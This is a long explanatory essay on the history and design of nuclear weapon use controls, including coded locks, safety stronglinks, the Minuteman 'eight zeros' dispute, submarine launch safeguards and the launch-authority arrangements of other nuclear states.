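The lock is one of several devices in a modern weapon that can keep electrical power from setting off a nuclear explosion. Many of them are switches that stay disconnected until the right signal arrives, but they protect against different things.

| Device | What makes it act | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | A secret code | Against people |
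| Intent stronglink | A set signal that a person enters | Against accidents |
| Trajectory stronglink | A set signal that follows the expected flight | Against accidents, and partly against people |
| Weaklink | Fire or a crash, which makes it fail | Against accidents |
| Command disablement | A person who triggers it | Against capture |
| Active protection | Tampering with the weapon | Against people |

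The Department of Defense requires two independent safety switches, called stronglinks, in each firing set, the unit that powers the detonators. One responds to a pattern of pulses that shows human intent. The weapon cannot store this pattern, so a person has to supply it. The other responds to a different pattern, which usually comes from a sensor inside the weapon once the weapon has followed its expected path. A wrong pattern jams the stronglink in the safe position. Having two helps because their failure rates multiply if the failures are independent. If each failed in one accident in a thousand, both would fail in one accident in a million.

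The pattern of pulses is called the *unique signal*. It is not secret, because it protects against accidents rather than people, but people easily mistake it for a code. Bellovin describes a 24-bit version, which allows about 16.8 million patterns, many more than a six-digit code does. Even so, the signal offers no security against someone who knows the pattern, while a six-digit code offers some as long as it stays secret.

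Sandia has always insisted on keeping the safety switches separate from the lock, in the hardware and even in the laboratory's organization. Stevens explains that they have to operate at different times. A safety switch should stay disconnected until as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. The lock should open as soon as possible after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. If one switch did both jobs, it would have to close too early to be safe or too late for the weapon to be ready when needed.

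The Air Force planned to keep the B61-5 bomb on alert in Europe on the F-4, an old aircraft with no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground when they entered the unlocking code, which he understood to be the latest practical moment. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the stronglink when it loaded the bombs, so they stood alert in peacetime without one of their two protections against an accidental explosion. The coded lock did not replace that protection because it was designed to prevent unauthorized use.

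Engineers must check that a device that controls use does not make the weapon less safe. A 1996 Department of Defense manual is referring to this assessment when it states that "use control and safety are inseparable". The statement is consistent with Sandia's account, because the two can still be built as separate parts.

The same manual distinguishes locks in the weapon from coded systems in the aircraft or missile that carries it. American long-range bombers have a Code Enable System that blocks the arming circuits of their bombs and cruise missiles, and silo missiles have a Positive Enable System that blocks launch. These systems are part of the aircraft or missile system, whereas a permissive action link stays with the weapon when it goes into storage or onto another aircraft. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, complained that people arguing over whether Minuteman missiles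 once had a code of eight zeros confuse the two kinds of lock.

### Disabling a weapon

A lock disables a weapon only temporarily. If enemy troops are about to overrun a base, its defenders may want to make sure the enemy can never use the weapons.

In the early 1960s that meant blowing the weapons up. Crews fastened explosive charges to the outside of each weapon in storage, and if those failed they were to burn the weapons with liquid fuel. Stevens watched troops rehearse this at storage sites in Europe and admired their efficiency. But on reflection he was troubled by the damage that destroying a whole site would do, because the explosions would scatter fine plutonium particles that people could inhale.

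Command disablement lets a person ruin essential parts of the warhead without an explosion. The active protection system works automatically, damaging or destroying critical parts when it detects an unauthorized attempt to reach them. This system meets much of the need that Jerome Wiesner, in 1962, left to further work. According to the Department of Defense, however, not every weapon has either feature.

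### Codes and the people who hold them

The code that unlocks a weapon is different from the codes that prove an order is genuine. Bellovin writes that neither the President's card nor the football contains the unlocking codes. A crew needs both a valid order and a working code.

Bellovin found that air bases held unlocking codes in encrypted form, scrambled so that nobody could read them without a key. He suggests that the message authorizing use could carry that key. If so, a base could keep the codes for its own bombs in a safe for years without being able to use them. In a war, headquarters would need to send only one short key instead of many codes, though the crews would still depend on receiving it.

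The military also has to change the codes, because officers who know them move to other posts and a code that headquarters released in a crisis is no longer secret afterward. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an independent reference site, reports that the military usually changes them on a regular schedule. For decades, crews did this with a mix of older and newer equipment that varied by weapon.

Sandia began work on a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995, and it went into operation for the weapons in Europe in November 2001. According to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*, the people in charge of the weapons use equipment at headquarters and bases to plan, store, change and track codes. Sandia and its manufacturing partner supplied enough field equipment for fifty kits, each the size of a small suitcase. When a crew recodes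 a modified B61 bomb, the system sends the new code to the weapon in encrypted form, so the code is never exposed during the change and the crew doesn't learn how to unlock the bomb.

This convenience required complex software, which ran to about 160,000 lines, excluding comments. Only specialists can judge whether a program of that size protects secret information and will also deliver the right code in a war, whereas anyone can see whether a dial lock is open.

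Codes can also enforce the two-person rule. Ordinarily, the rule depends on the second person's attention and courage. If each person knows only half of the code, neither can unlock the weapon alone, even if the other is asleep or has been overpowered. Some of the mechanical locks allowed for a split code, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive describes permissive action links as requiring two different codes to be entered at nearly the same time.

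Splitting a code between two people makes it weaker against either of them, since each has only the other half to guess. With ten tries, someone holding half of a four-digit code would have a one in ten chance of guessing the rest. The chance would be one in 100 for a six-digit code and one in 100,000 for a twelve-digit code. Long codes are therefore more useful against insiders than a comparison of full code lengths suggests. Giving each person a separate full-length code would avoid this problem. Neither method prevents misuse if both people agree to it.

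### Did the locks lead to public-key cryptography?

In public-key cryptography, a person publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message that only the private key will open, or to check a digital signature that only the private key could have made. Jim Frazer, a former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency, said that Kennedy's 1962 order had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. He was speaking at an event for the retirement of Gus Simmons, a Sandia specialist who had worked on use control, and Simmons agreed.

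The claim remains unproven. Another researcher, Matt Blaze, requested the order from the Kennedy Library, which had it and its supporting memorandum declassified, mostly intact. Bellovin found no requirement for public-key methods in the locks, nor any hint that the locks used them. Codes of six or twelve digits are also too short for any known public-key system. Sandia built a prototype lock with public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the military never deployed it. Bellovin guesses that the need to prove where an arming code came from led the agency to digital signatures, but he has no document to show it. There is better evidence for the rival British claim to have invented public-key encryption.

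### What a lock cannot do

The same code unlocks a weapon whether the order to use it is wise, mistaken or insane. In 1973, Major Hering asked how a launch officer could know that an order came from a sane president. A lock on every warhead would not have helped answer his question, because a correct code shows at most that it came from someone who had it.

A lock does not restrain the people who hold the code. The Department of Defense relies on screening to do that. Officials investigate people's backgrounds, check their health and personnel files, and interview them before they can work with nuclear weapons, then keep reviewing their reliability. Screening may catch a drinking problem or a serious grudge, but it is much less likely to catch a sound officer who decides in the middle of a battle that he has to act. It also does not apply to the President.

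Guards are still necessary. Stevens defines use control as the protection that remains once physical security has failed and an adversary has reached the weapon.

A lock also leaves a loyal crew unable to use the weapon if the code does not arrive, and the equipment can fail. Soon after the first locks reached Europe, the batteries and chargers that powered the coding equipment began causing problems, and Sandia sent two engineers to help the crews. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lists both "denial of authorized use" and deliberate unauthorized use among the dangers its programme must guard against.

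## Where locks came late, stood open or were left out

A coded lock works only if it is fitted to the weapon and set to a code that the people beside the weapon don't know. Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered only part of the arsenal. It was titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", according to Interhack's transcription, *National Security Action Memorandum 160*. Separate, later decisions covered long-range bombers, silo missiles and submarines, and until 1997 submarine crews could physically launch without a code from outside.

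### The pace of fitting

| Date | Weapons | State of the locks |
|---|---|---|
| June 1962 | American weapons in the NATO commands | Kennedy orders permissive action links |
| October 1962 | Jupiter missiles in Turkey | No coded lock yet |
| 1974 | Tactical weapons, including some in Greece or Turkey | Some still have no link |
| 1976 | Tactical weapons | Fitting complete |
| 1977 | Minuteman missiles | Crews first need a code from outside |
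| 1981 | Weapons with links | About half the links are still mechanical combination locks |
| October 1997 | Missile submarines | Crews first need a code from outside |

The entries for 1974, 1981 and 1997 follow Bellovin. Some accounts apply the 1981 figure only to American weapons in Europe.

The State Department had worried about the Jupiters before Kennedy's order. In 1961 Chester Bowles, the Under Secretary of State, asked McNamara to make sure that the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was putting "the best feasible methods of control" into effect. The missiles still had no coded lock when the Cuban missile crisis began, so the President's control over them depended on the American commander in Turkey acting in time. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs told the commander to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone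 launch them without the President's explicit permission.

Even the largest programme Wiesner described was due to finish in August 1964, so any weapon in Greece or Turkey that lacked a link in 1974 was ten years late. The delay may be partly because the job kept growing. In 1967 McNamara put the number of American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe at 7,000. Military resistance probably slowed the work too, though it is hard to say by how much.

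The mechanical locks still in use in 1981 were also a sign of delay. Wiesner had proposed them as a temporary measure for bombs that could not easily take an electromechanical lock. Nineteen years later, soldiers would still have had to receive the correct combination and dial it at each of these weapons.

Kennedy's order also covered bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, but later accounts describe the Navy's weapons as having no active link at sea. Some, such as nuclear depth charges, had a link, but the Navy switched it on only when it brought them ashore. Either the Navy never fully carried out that part of the order or somebody later relaxed it.

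### Greece and Turkey in 1974

American officials had worried about weapons in Turkey since the first arrived in the late 1950s, and an army coup in May 1960 gave them a new reason. Late that year, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told the State Department that coup leaders might seize a poorly protected weapon and use it to threaten their rivals. They called this "a real threat in Turkey" and claimed that Norstad had twice almost ordered all the weapons out. Norstad denied that claim and said officers had only reviewed the evacuation plans they routinely kept.

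On 15 July 1974, the military government of Greece organized a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO and had American nuclear weapons on their soil. The Department of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank* describes how the Greek government collapsed and Greece withdrew its forces from NATO while Watergate absorbed Nixon's attention.

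According to the memoirs of Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, Schlesinger learned during the crisis that many tactical weapons still had no permissive action link and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the American weapons. Bellovin writes that the army and air force of one of the two countries "apparently" had a standoff over the weapons, but he doesn't name the country. The reports agree that American officials feared losing physical control of the weapons, but they are much too vague to show that anyone came close to taking one.

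Kissinger told the British Foreign Secretary, James Callaghan, by telephone that the weapons in both countries "had been secured", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. He could have meant that the Americans had posted more guards, removed parts or moved the weapons.

The worry lasted into 1975. Congress had stopped military aid to Turkey over the invasion, and Turkey responded by closing American bases. On 9 August General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Ford that the Turks were behaving responsibly, but that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably meaning the storage sites. To avoid a "nasty incident", Schlesinger proposed telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons.

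In 1974, locks would have made a stolen weapon hard to use, at least for a time. They would not have stopped a Greek or Turkish unit from taking one, and a government holding a bomb it couldn't detonate would still have caused a crisis in the alliance. About two years later, all tactical weapons had locks. If Reed's story is right, the scare over Cyprus may have done more to complete Kennedy's programme than his order had in the previous decade.

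### General Power

Kennedy's order did not cover Strategic Air Command, which had the long-range bombers and the silo missiles. General Thomas Power commanded it from 1957 to 1964. According to the biographical note in *Thomas S. Power Oral History Interview* (1964), from 1960 he also directed the staff that chose the targets for the national war plan. The head of Strategic Air Command was among the officers Eisenhower had authorized in advance to retaliate, and the weapons of Power's crews had no coded locks.

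A general who served under Power later recalled, "I used to worry that General Power was not stable." He added that Power controlled a great many weapons, could launch the force under certain conditions, and knew it. Bellovin attributes the quotation to Lauris Norstad, whom he calls the deputy commander of Strategic Air Command. That must be a mistake, because Norstad was NATO's supreme commander in Europe for most of Power's time in command. Other accounts name General Horace Wade, who was Power's subordinate and is much more likely to have said it. The quotation comes through Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995), so it is a secondhand recollection.

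The speaker was describing the days before "real positive control", which an editor explains in brackets as coded locks. The editor may be wrong, because Strategic Air Command used "positive control" for its rule that bombers sent toward the Soviet Union had to turn back unless ordered to continue. Either way, the quotation is evidence that a senior colleague distrusted Power's judgement, but not that Power ever planned an unauthorized attack.

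McNamara did push Power out. When a newspaper reporter asked about rumours that he might quit, Power answered, "I'm not quitting. They are asking me to leave." Time, which reported the exchange, noted that by the time he left he would have completed 35 years of service and would have to retire anyway. In the same conversation, Power insisted that the country needed a new manned bomber. Time did not connect his departure with fears about an unauthorized launch.

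Coded locks might not have restrained Power. Bellovin writes that when the Air Force later put coded switches on missiles in the United States, it meant them to restrain the crews who would turn the keys, and senior officers had the codes.

### The eight zeros

In January 2004 Bruce Blair asked McNamara about the locks on the Minuteman, the silo missile that entered service in 1962. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential for preventing an unauthorized launch. Blair told him the locks had been there but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked, "Who the hell authorized that?"

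Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, alleged that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to eight zeros to get around the safeguard, because it worried more about a lock blocking a wartime order than about an unauthorized launch. According to the National Park Service, Blair had been a launch officer in the early 1970s, in a bunker that controlled ten Minuteman missiles and served as backup for forty more. He wrote that his checklist required the crew to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled any digit other than zero.

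The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether this was true. The Pentagon answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair quotes the same sentence with the words "enable or launch". Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command, and crews did this before they turned their keys.

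Blair (2015) replied with passages from the Air Force's own technical manuals. The launch centre had a panel with eight numbered wheels for entering a code. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the wheels "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on the panel by 45 degrees, which made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the enable command. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. A step for inserting an unlock code first appears in a manual dated March 1978, after the panels had been replaced.

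Both sides may be literally right. The manual's mention of a "secure code" suggests that the equipment stored a separate electronic code, and that the zeros were only the position the wheels had to be in for the switch to work. If so, the Air Force could truthfully deny that the code itself was eight zeros, and Blair could still be right that a crew needed only to leave the wheels at zero. The denial could also be true simply because nobody has ever launched a Minuteman in war, so no code has ever been "used" for that purpose, but then it would be useless to Congress.

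Whether the crew needed anything from outside the bunker mattered far more than the digits of the code. The command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, says the command needed to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from it. From then on, the code would arrive in the message ordering the launch. So before 1977, the launch centres already held the code that enabled the missiles, though crews still had to follow the two-person rule and turn two keys together.

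Blair's account of motive has less support. He joined the Air Force in 1972, about ten years after the first Minutemen entered service, so he did not witness the original decision. The manuals describe how the panel worked but do not give the reason for its design. The military's well-known fear of locks failing in wartime makes his explanation plausible. Blair is the only source for McNamara's reaction.

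Bellovin objects that Blair was wrong to call the device a permissive action link, because the code belonged to the missile's launch system and not to the warhead. The launch lock would therefore not have protected a warhead that somebody had removed from its missile. The zeros defeated the safeguard McNamara believed he had installed, but they did not violate Kennedy's 1962 order, which was about weapons in NATO. Bellovin was not particularly surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction in a lock or a procedure would prevent the use of nuclear weapons.

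After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair pressed it to activate the locks, first in letters and then through members of Congress. He and Garry Brewer made the same case in a 1977 article on the terrorist threat to nuclear programmes. Bellovin credits him with the change, but the official history that Blair found attributes it to a programme called Rivet Save. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. Each would have to work more often, so the command decided to let one member of a crew sleep on duty, which Blair says crews had been doing all along. Allowing this weakened the two-person rule, and requiring a code from outside would compensate. New panels take time to design and build, so the command had probably started on them before the article appeared. Blair's earlier letters may still have had some influence.

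### Why the Navy held out

For decades the Navy persuaded the government that its missile submarines did not need a coded lock. Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain who managed weapon safety programmes at a research laboratory, explains the Navy's reasoning in an article for the Naval Submarine League. The Navy argued that a pilot and co-pilot, or two officers in a bunker, might start a nuclear war on their own, but that a submarine launch was so complicated and involved so many people that a lock would be redundant.

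The Navy's weapons were also less exposed than those in Europe. No allied troops shared custody of them, and an enemy could not overrun a submarine at sea. Sending a code to a submarine was much harder than sending one to an airfield. The slowest radio system, whose signals penetrate deepest into the sea, carried about one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it that way would have taken about 40 minutes. A submarine nearer the surface could use faster radio, but adding a code would still have made the message longer.

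Before October 1997 a submarine carried everything its crew needed to launch. One safe, which took two people to open, held both the captain's key and the sealed codes for checking an order. When a message arrived, the crew compared it with those codes, checked that it decoded properly, and considered whether it made sense in the circumstances. The captain then announced over the ship's loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed, using different words than in exercises. The executive officer repeated the order on a separate telephone circuit, and the missile crew could act only after hearing both.

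These procedures would have made it very hard for a captain to launch alone. They gave less protection against a group of officers acting together, because the missile system worked whether or not a message had arrived. Most of the many people needed for a launch acted on what they heard from the captain and the executive officer without checking the message themselves, so only some of them would have had to join a conspiracy.

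In 1992 a commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. It recommended locking a critical part of each submarine's launch system in a safe that the crew could not open. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered this, and Clinton later made it a presidential directive. According to Lyman, the commission dismissed the idea of a rogue crew as a fallacy. It recommended the safe because the end of the Cold War had made some loss of readiness acceptable, and because a second code from outside would make a loyal crew more confident that an order was genuine.

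The Navy chose to lock the captain's key in a new safe. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either is enough, so the failure of one lock will not prevent a launch. A team on shore sets the combination in two groups, each of which knows only half. The crew works out the combination from a value in the launch message while preparing the missiles, to avoid delay. The message did not have to be made longer. The Navy installed the safes in the summer of 1997 and put the system fully into effect on 1 October. The design could not change any equipment shared with Britain, whose submarines carry the same missile without a coded lock.

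Lyman insists that the safe is not a permissive action link, because it locks up one component of the launch system and not the individual weapons. It has a similar practical effect on a crew without an order, but it is a weaker barrier than a lock deep inside a warhead. The safe stays aboard with the crew for months at a time.

### Telling a working lock from a nominal one

An inspector could test whether a lock restrains a weapon's crew by asking what they would still need if everyone on site wanted to use the weapon. Before 1977, the crew in a Minuteman bunker would have needed nothing more. If the crew would need a code, the inspector also needs to find every place where it is kept, because the lock does not restrain the people there.

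Written procedures can be used to check whether a crew had a working lock, because such a lock requires the crew to enter a number it did not have before the order came. The 1973 Minuteman checklist had no such step, but the 1978 one did. McNamara could have been correctly told that every missile had its lock and still have been wrong about what a crew could do.

The inspector should also check that the code is changed regularly. Blair claims that thousands of former crew members could confirm that the code was all zeros. Regular changes leave evidence the inspector can ask to see, such as dated records, equipment for entering the new code, and the names of the people who entered it. On submarines, the inspector could also ask whether the two halves of the shore team had stayed separate.

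The inspector would also need a list of the weapons without locks, by type and location, with the reason for each exemption and the date of its last review by someone outside the service. Some reasons are good. The Navy could fairly argue that nobody was likely to capture a submarine, but that did not cover what its own officers could do. The list should include weapons that arrived after the original order, since officials can report steady progress while new weapons without locks keep arriving.

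What an inspector learns depends on whom they ask. The Air Force's 2014 document for Congress showed the newer launch panel and, according to Blair, contained no indication that a different one had preceded it. Where procedures are used instead of a lock, the inspector also has to find out whether people follow them. Air Force records that Blair cites list nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. Many were mechanical failures, but some were deliberate violations of the safety rules.

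## How other nuclear states keep or share the decision

The other eight nuclear-armed states have published far less than the United States about who may order nuclear use. In 2019, Lewis and Tertrais compared the arrangements of all nine. The table is based on their findings and includes later changes, mainly in Pakistan, North Korea and China.

| State | Who decides | Advance authority | Peacetime storage of warheads | Coded locks | Evidence |
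|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President, with an unclear role for the defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Only through the Perimeter system | On long-range missiles; most others in separate depots | Yes | Fair up to the 1990s, thin since |
| Britain | Prime minister | Sealed letters to submarine captains | On missiles aboard submarines | No | Good |
| France | President | None known | With submarines and at air bases | Yes | Good on the law; codes and some successors secret |
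| China | Central Military Commission, in practice probably Xi Jinping | None known | Traditionally apart from missiles, now changing | Launch codes reported, locks on warheads unconfirmed | Thin |
| India | Prime minister, through a Political Council | None known | Traditionally apart from missiles, except on submarines | Unconfirmed | Fair on structure, thin on procedure |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | The law permits it; no grant confirmed | Reportedly apart from missiles | Yes, of Pakistani design | Good on the law; otherwise mostly officials' word |
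| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | A 2022 law orders an automatic strike if command is in danger | Unknown | Unknown | Published law, almost nothing on practice |
| Israel | Prime minister and at least one other person | None known | Unknown | One unconfirmed report of three keys | Poor, because Israel does not admit having the weapons |

### One leader or several

Slocombe (2006), in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that in every nuclear state where anything is known about the arrangements, only the most senior political leaders can authorize nuclear use. Wellerstein adds that in practically every nuclear state, one person seems to hold this authority. Lewis and Tertrais think practice may differ from the law. Prime ministers in Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel depend on their colleagues, so they would probably not decide alone even where the rules let them. France and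 Russia are closer to the American model, in which voters elect one person who also commands the armed forces.

Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries take threats from governments led by prime ministers less seriously. Nobody has fully tested those threats, but the finding counts against the argument that deterrence needs a single decision-maker.

The French president can order a strike without consulting anyone. Testimony suggests that the general who heads his personal military staff authenticates the order with a code of his own. Alongside the chain that carries the order, a second chain of officials checks that it comes from the legitimate authority and that the forces do exactly what it requires. Most of these officials are gendarmes who report to the defence minister's office, so the commanders whose weapons they watch cannot give them orders. This second chain is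 an unusually strong check on the forces, but it does not restrain the president. When Emmanuel Macron offered in March 2025 to discuss extending French nuclear protection to European allies, he said that the decision would stay with the French president.

China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has the formal authority to order nuclear use. It had seven members in 2017, and Xi Jinping was the only civilian, so Lewis and Tertrais think the decision would probably be his alone. By late January 2026, expulsions and investigations had left Xi and one general as the only members in good standing, which makes collective deliberation look even less likely. If Xi died unexpectedly, there would be no obvious successor, because a different person ranks second to him in each of his three offices.

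Gregory Kulacki, an analyst of Chinese nuclear policy, believes that China's missiles and warheads come under different commands, and that the leadership sends each a separate order. If so, a missile brigade that received a forged launch order would still need another organization to bring it the warheads. A submarine on patrol cannot work this way because it has to carry its warheads. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. If China means to fire those missiles quickly, it will need to keep their warheads on them too.

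Israel reportedly decided in 1967 that a nuclear order would need the prime minister and at least one other person, probably the defence minister. It isn't clear whether the second person has to consent or only confirms that the order is genuine. Israeli prime ministers have often also served as defence minister, which would leave one person in both roles unless somebody else steps in. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that the arrangement also required the army chief and later the head of the air force, but nobody has confirmed this.

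### Moscow's briefcases

A Russian nuclear launch takes two commands. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the military's central headquarters) first prepare a permission command together. The General Staff, which holds the codes, then sends the launch command to the forces over different communications systems. Russia's deterrence policy, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

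Russia's president and defence minister each have a briefcase called a Cheget, and the chief of the General Staff probably has one too. The Soviet Union introduced the Chegets in 1985 so that leaders could still give an order during a surprise attack. A Cheget is a communications device, unlike the American nuclear football as most accounts describe it. According to Lewis and Tertrais, a Cheget is neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. Bruce Blair wrote that in the late Soviet system the president and the defence minister had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the General Staff and the commanders of the forces together had the ability to use them.

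During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house in Crimea, which made his Cheget nuclear briefcase useless. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was one of the plotters, had another. Nothing suggests that they considered a nuclear strike. But for about three days Gorbachev, who held release authority, could not have ordered a strike or stopped one, and officers whose loyalty was in doubt controlled the launch system.

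It is unclear whether the defence minister can block a launch. If the General Staff needs his code as well as the president's, Russia already has something like the second consent that some American reformers want, although the minister owes his job to the president. Lewis and Tertrais ask a similar question about 2008 to 2012, when Dmitry Medvedev was president and Putin was prime minister. On paper Medvedev, not Putin, could order nuclear use, but it is hard to believe that he would have done so against Putin's wishes.

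Moscow has also kept many warheads away from the troops who would fire them. The 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry looks after the warheads and answers directly to the minister. An air force general who wanted to arm his bombers without permission would have to persuade or overpower people outside his command. This separation protects best against misuse of short-range weapons and bombs, but does little for missiles in silos, which already have their warheads. Researchers don't know whether the directorate would need a separate order to release warheads or whether the launch authorization would cover that.

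### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared decapitation, as Eisenhower did, but they distrusted advance permission. They built Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order after an attack has destroyed the normal chain of command. The Kremlin or the General Staff must first switch it on, presumably in a crisis. Officers on duty can then launch special rockets only if nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory and all contact with the political and military leaders has failed. In flight, the rockets transmit the launch order to the surviving forces.

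Perimeter still requires a person to act, although people often call it a doomsday machine. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish it from the "Dead Hand", a fully automatic version that Soviet designers considered in the 1980s but never put into service. The United States had comparable communications rockets until 1991, but it relied on them to relay an order and did not combine them with Perimeter's conditions.

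Perimeter is a form of advance authority. Eisenhower relied on senior commanders to judge whether his conditions were met, whereas Soviet leaders had equipment check some of theirs and left the last step to duty officers of much lower rank. Perimeter's test was in one way stricter than Eisenhower's instructions to his Atlantic commander, because it required nuclear explosions as well as silence from the capital.

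Perimeter's defenders argue that it makes a hasty launch less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning can switch it on and wait, because he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies. This is plausible, but only if the leader trusts the system more than he fears losing his missiles in their silos. Another drawback is that the officers in the bunker might have to start the last stage of a nuclear war without knowing who was alive or whether anyone was negotiating. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

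### Cuba, 1962

Central control was much harder to maintain when the Soviet Union sent nuclear weapons to Cuba. Besides the longer-range missiles that caused the crisis, General Issa Pliyev's forces had about a hundred smaller warheads for battlefield rockets, cruise missiles and bombers. As far as anyone knows, none had a coded lock. An American invasion could have cut Pliyev off from Moscow within hours.

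In January 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, told a conference in Havana that the Soviet commander there, General Issa Pliyev, had been free to fire his battlefield nuclear rockets at an invading force without asking Moscow. The scholar Mark Kramer replied that the documents did not support this. In September 1962 the Defence Ministry drafted an order giving Pliyev this authority if he lost contact with Moscow, but the minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. On 22 October, shortly before Kennedy announced the blockade, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to resist with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October Moscow expressly forbade him to use even the short-range nuclear weapons without its approval.

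Gribkov maintained that Nikita Khrushchev had given the permission orally in July, before Pliyev left for Cuba. Both accounts could be right if Khrushchev said something of the kind in July and changed his mind in October. The telegrams show fairly clearly that Pliyev had no authority on 27 October. But the telegrams were only instructions, and the warheads, their custodians and the launch crews were all on the island. If American troops had landed and Pliyev had lost radio contact, he would have had to choose between obeying the ban and using the weapons to save his army.

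On 27 October American destroyers also cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo, and its crew could not communicate with Moscow while submerged. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer aboard, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking with the political officer and with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and then surfaced.

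There is only weak evidence for the rule in the popular version, in which three officers had to agree before firing and Arkhipov alone refused. Arkhipov was on B-59 because the brigade's staff happened to be travelling in it, and the other submarines in the group had no equivalent officer. Some veterans of the voyage doubt that Savitsky gave the order at all. They also disagree about the rules. Under the written orders, only Moscow could authorize use of the torpedo, but several men remembered admirals hinting before departure that they could use it if the Americans attacked. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of the signals they would use to order submarines to surface, but the captains apparently never received it.

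Whatever Savitsky ordered, no device would have stopped him if the officers around him had agreed. The incident is good evidence that an isolated crew can mistake a signal for an attack, but much weaker evidence that a formal rule of consent prevented a nuclear war.

### Britain's sealed letters

Only the prime minister can authorize British nuclear use. A Cabinet Office civilian and a military officer authenticate the order, which then goes to the naval headquarters at Northwood. Two people check it again at each stage. On the submarine, the captain and his executive officer open a safe to get the codes and the firing trigger. Lewis and Tertrais consulted former officials who vigorously dispute some historians' belief that the chief of the defence staff had to add his own codes before an order was valid.

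All of Britain's own nuclear weapons are on four submarines. Since 1972 each prime minister has written a letter to each of the four captains, to be opened if an attack destroys the government. Officials have given prime ministers options including retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The letters stay in a safe on board, and the government destroys them unread when the prime minister leaves office.

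If the British prime minister's letter orders or forbids retaliation, the captain who opens it has less discretion than commanders had under Eisenhower's advance permission. The prime minister has already decided how to respond, though the captain still has to judge whether Britain has been destroyed. If the letter leaves the choice to the captain, he has as much discretion as any commander had under Eisenhower, and arguably more.

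The letters are meant as the last step in a long chain of authority. A prime minister can secretly name up to three ministers as nuclear deputies, who would take over in a fixed order. Governments dropped this practice after the Cold War and brought it back in 2001. During the Cold War, the Royal Air Force's Strike Command also had standing authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack if neither the prime minister nor any deputy could be reached.

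Britain has never put American-style coded locks on its own weapons. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser, urged the defence secretary, Denis Healey, to fit them. The Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence argued that so many people have to act together to launch from a submarine that locks "are not relevant to the SSBN domain" (an SSBN is a submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles).

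The American navy used this argument until 1997, and it has the same weakness in Britain, because a few officers could mislead the rest of the crew. The argument never covered the Royal Air Force. Until Britain retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, crews armed them with a simple key that the press compared to a bicycle-lock key.

The better argument for doing without the locks is that a captain opens his letter because nobody ashore can answer him. If he needed a code from London, he could not carry out an order in the letter to retaliate, and if the code were on board, the lock would restrain him less. Britain usually has just one armed submarine at sea and no large reserve of other forces, so it would lose more than the United States if a code failed to arrive. Without locks, however, British control depends on the character of a few officers. No British captain is known to have abused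 that trust, but a captain would be most tempted to do so in a kind of war that Britain has not yet fought.

In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. British pilots would therefore train to deliver bombs that have coded locks and that an American president would have to release.

### Pakistan's council and its generals

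Under a 2010 law, Pakistan's National Command Authority has nine members: the prime minister, four other ministers and four senior officers. In 2003 the Authority adopted the principle that a decision should be unanimous, but a retired general who ran the nuclear programme later said that a majority would be enough. A committee with much the same membership handles questions of nuclear use.

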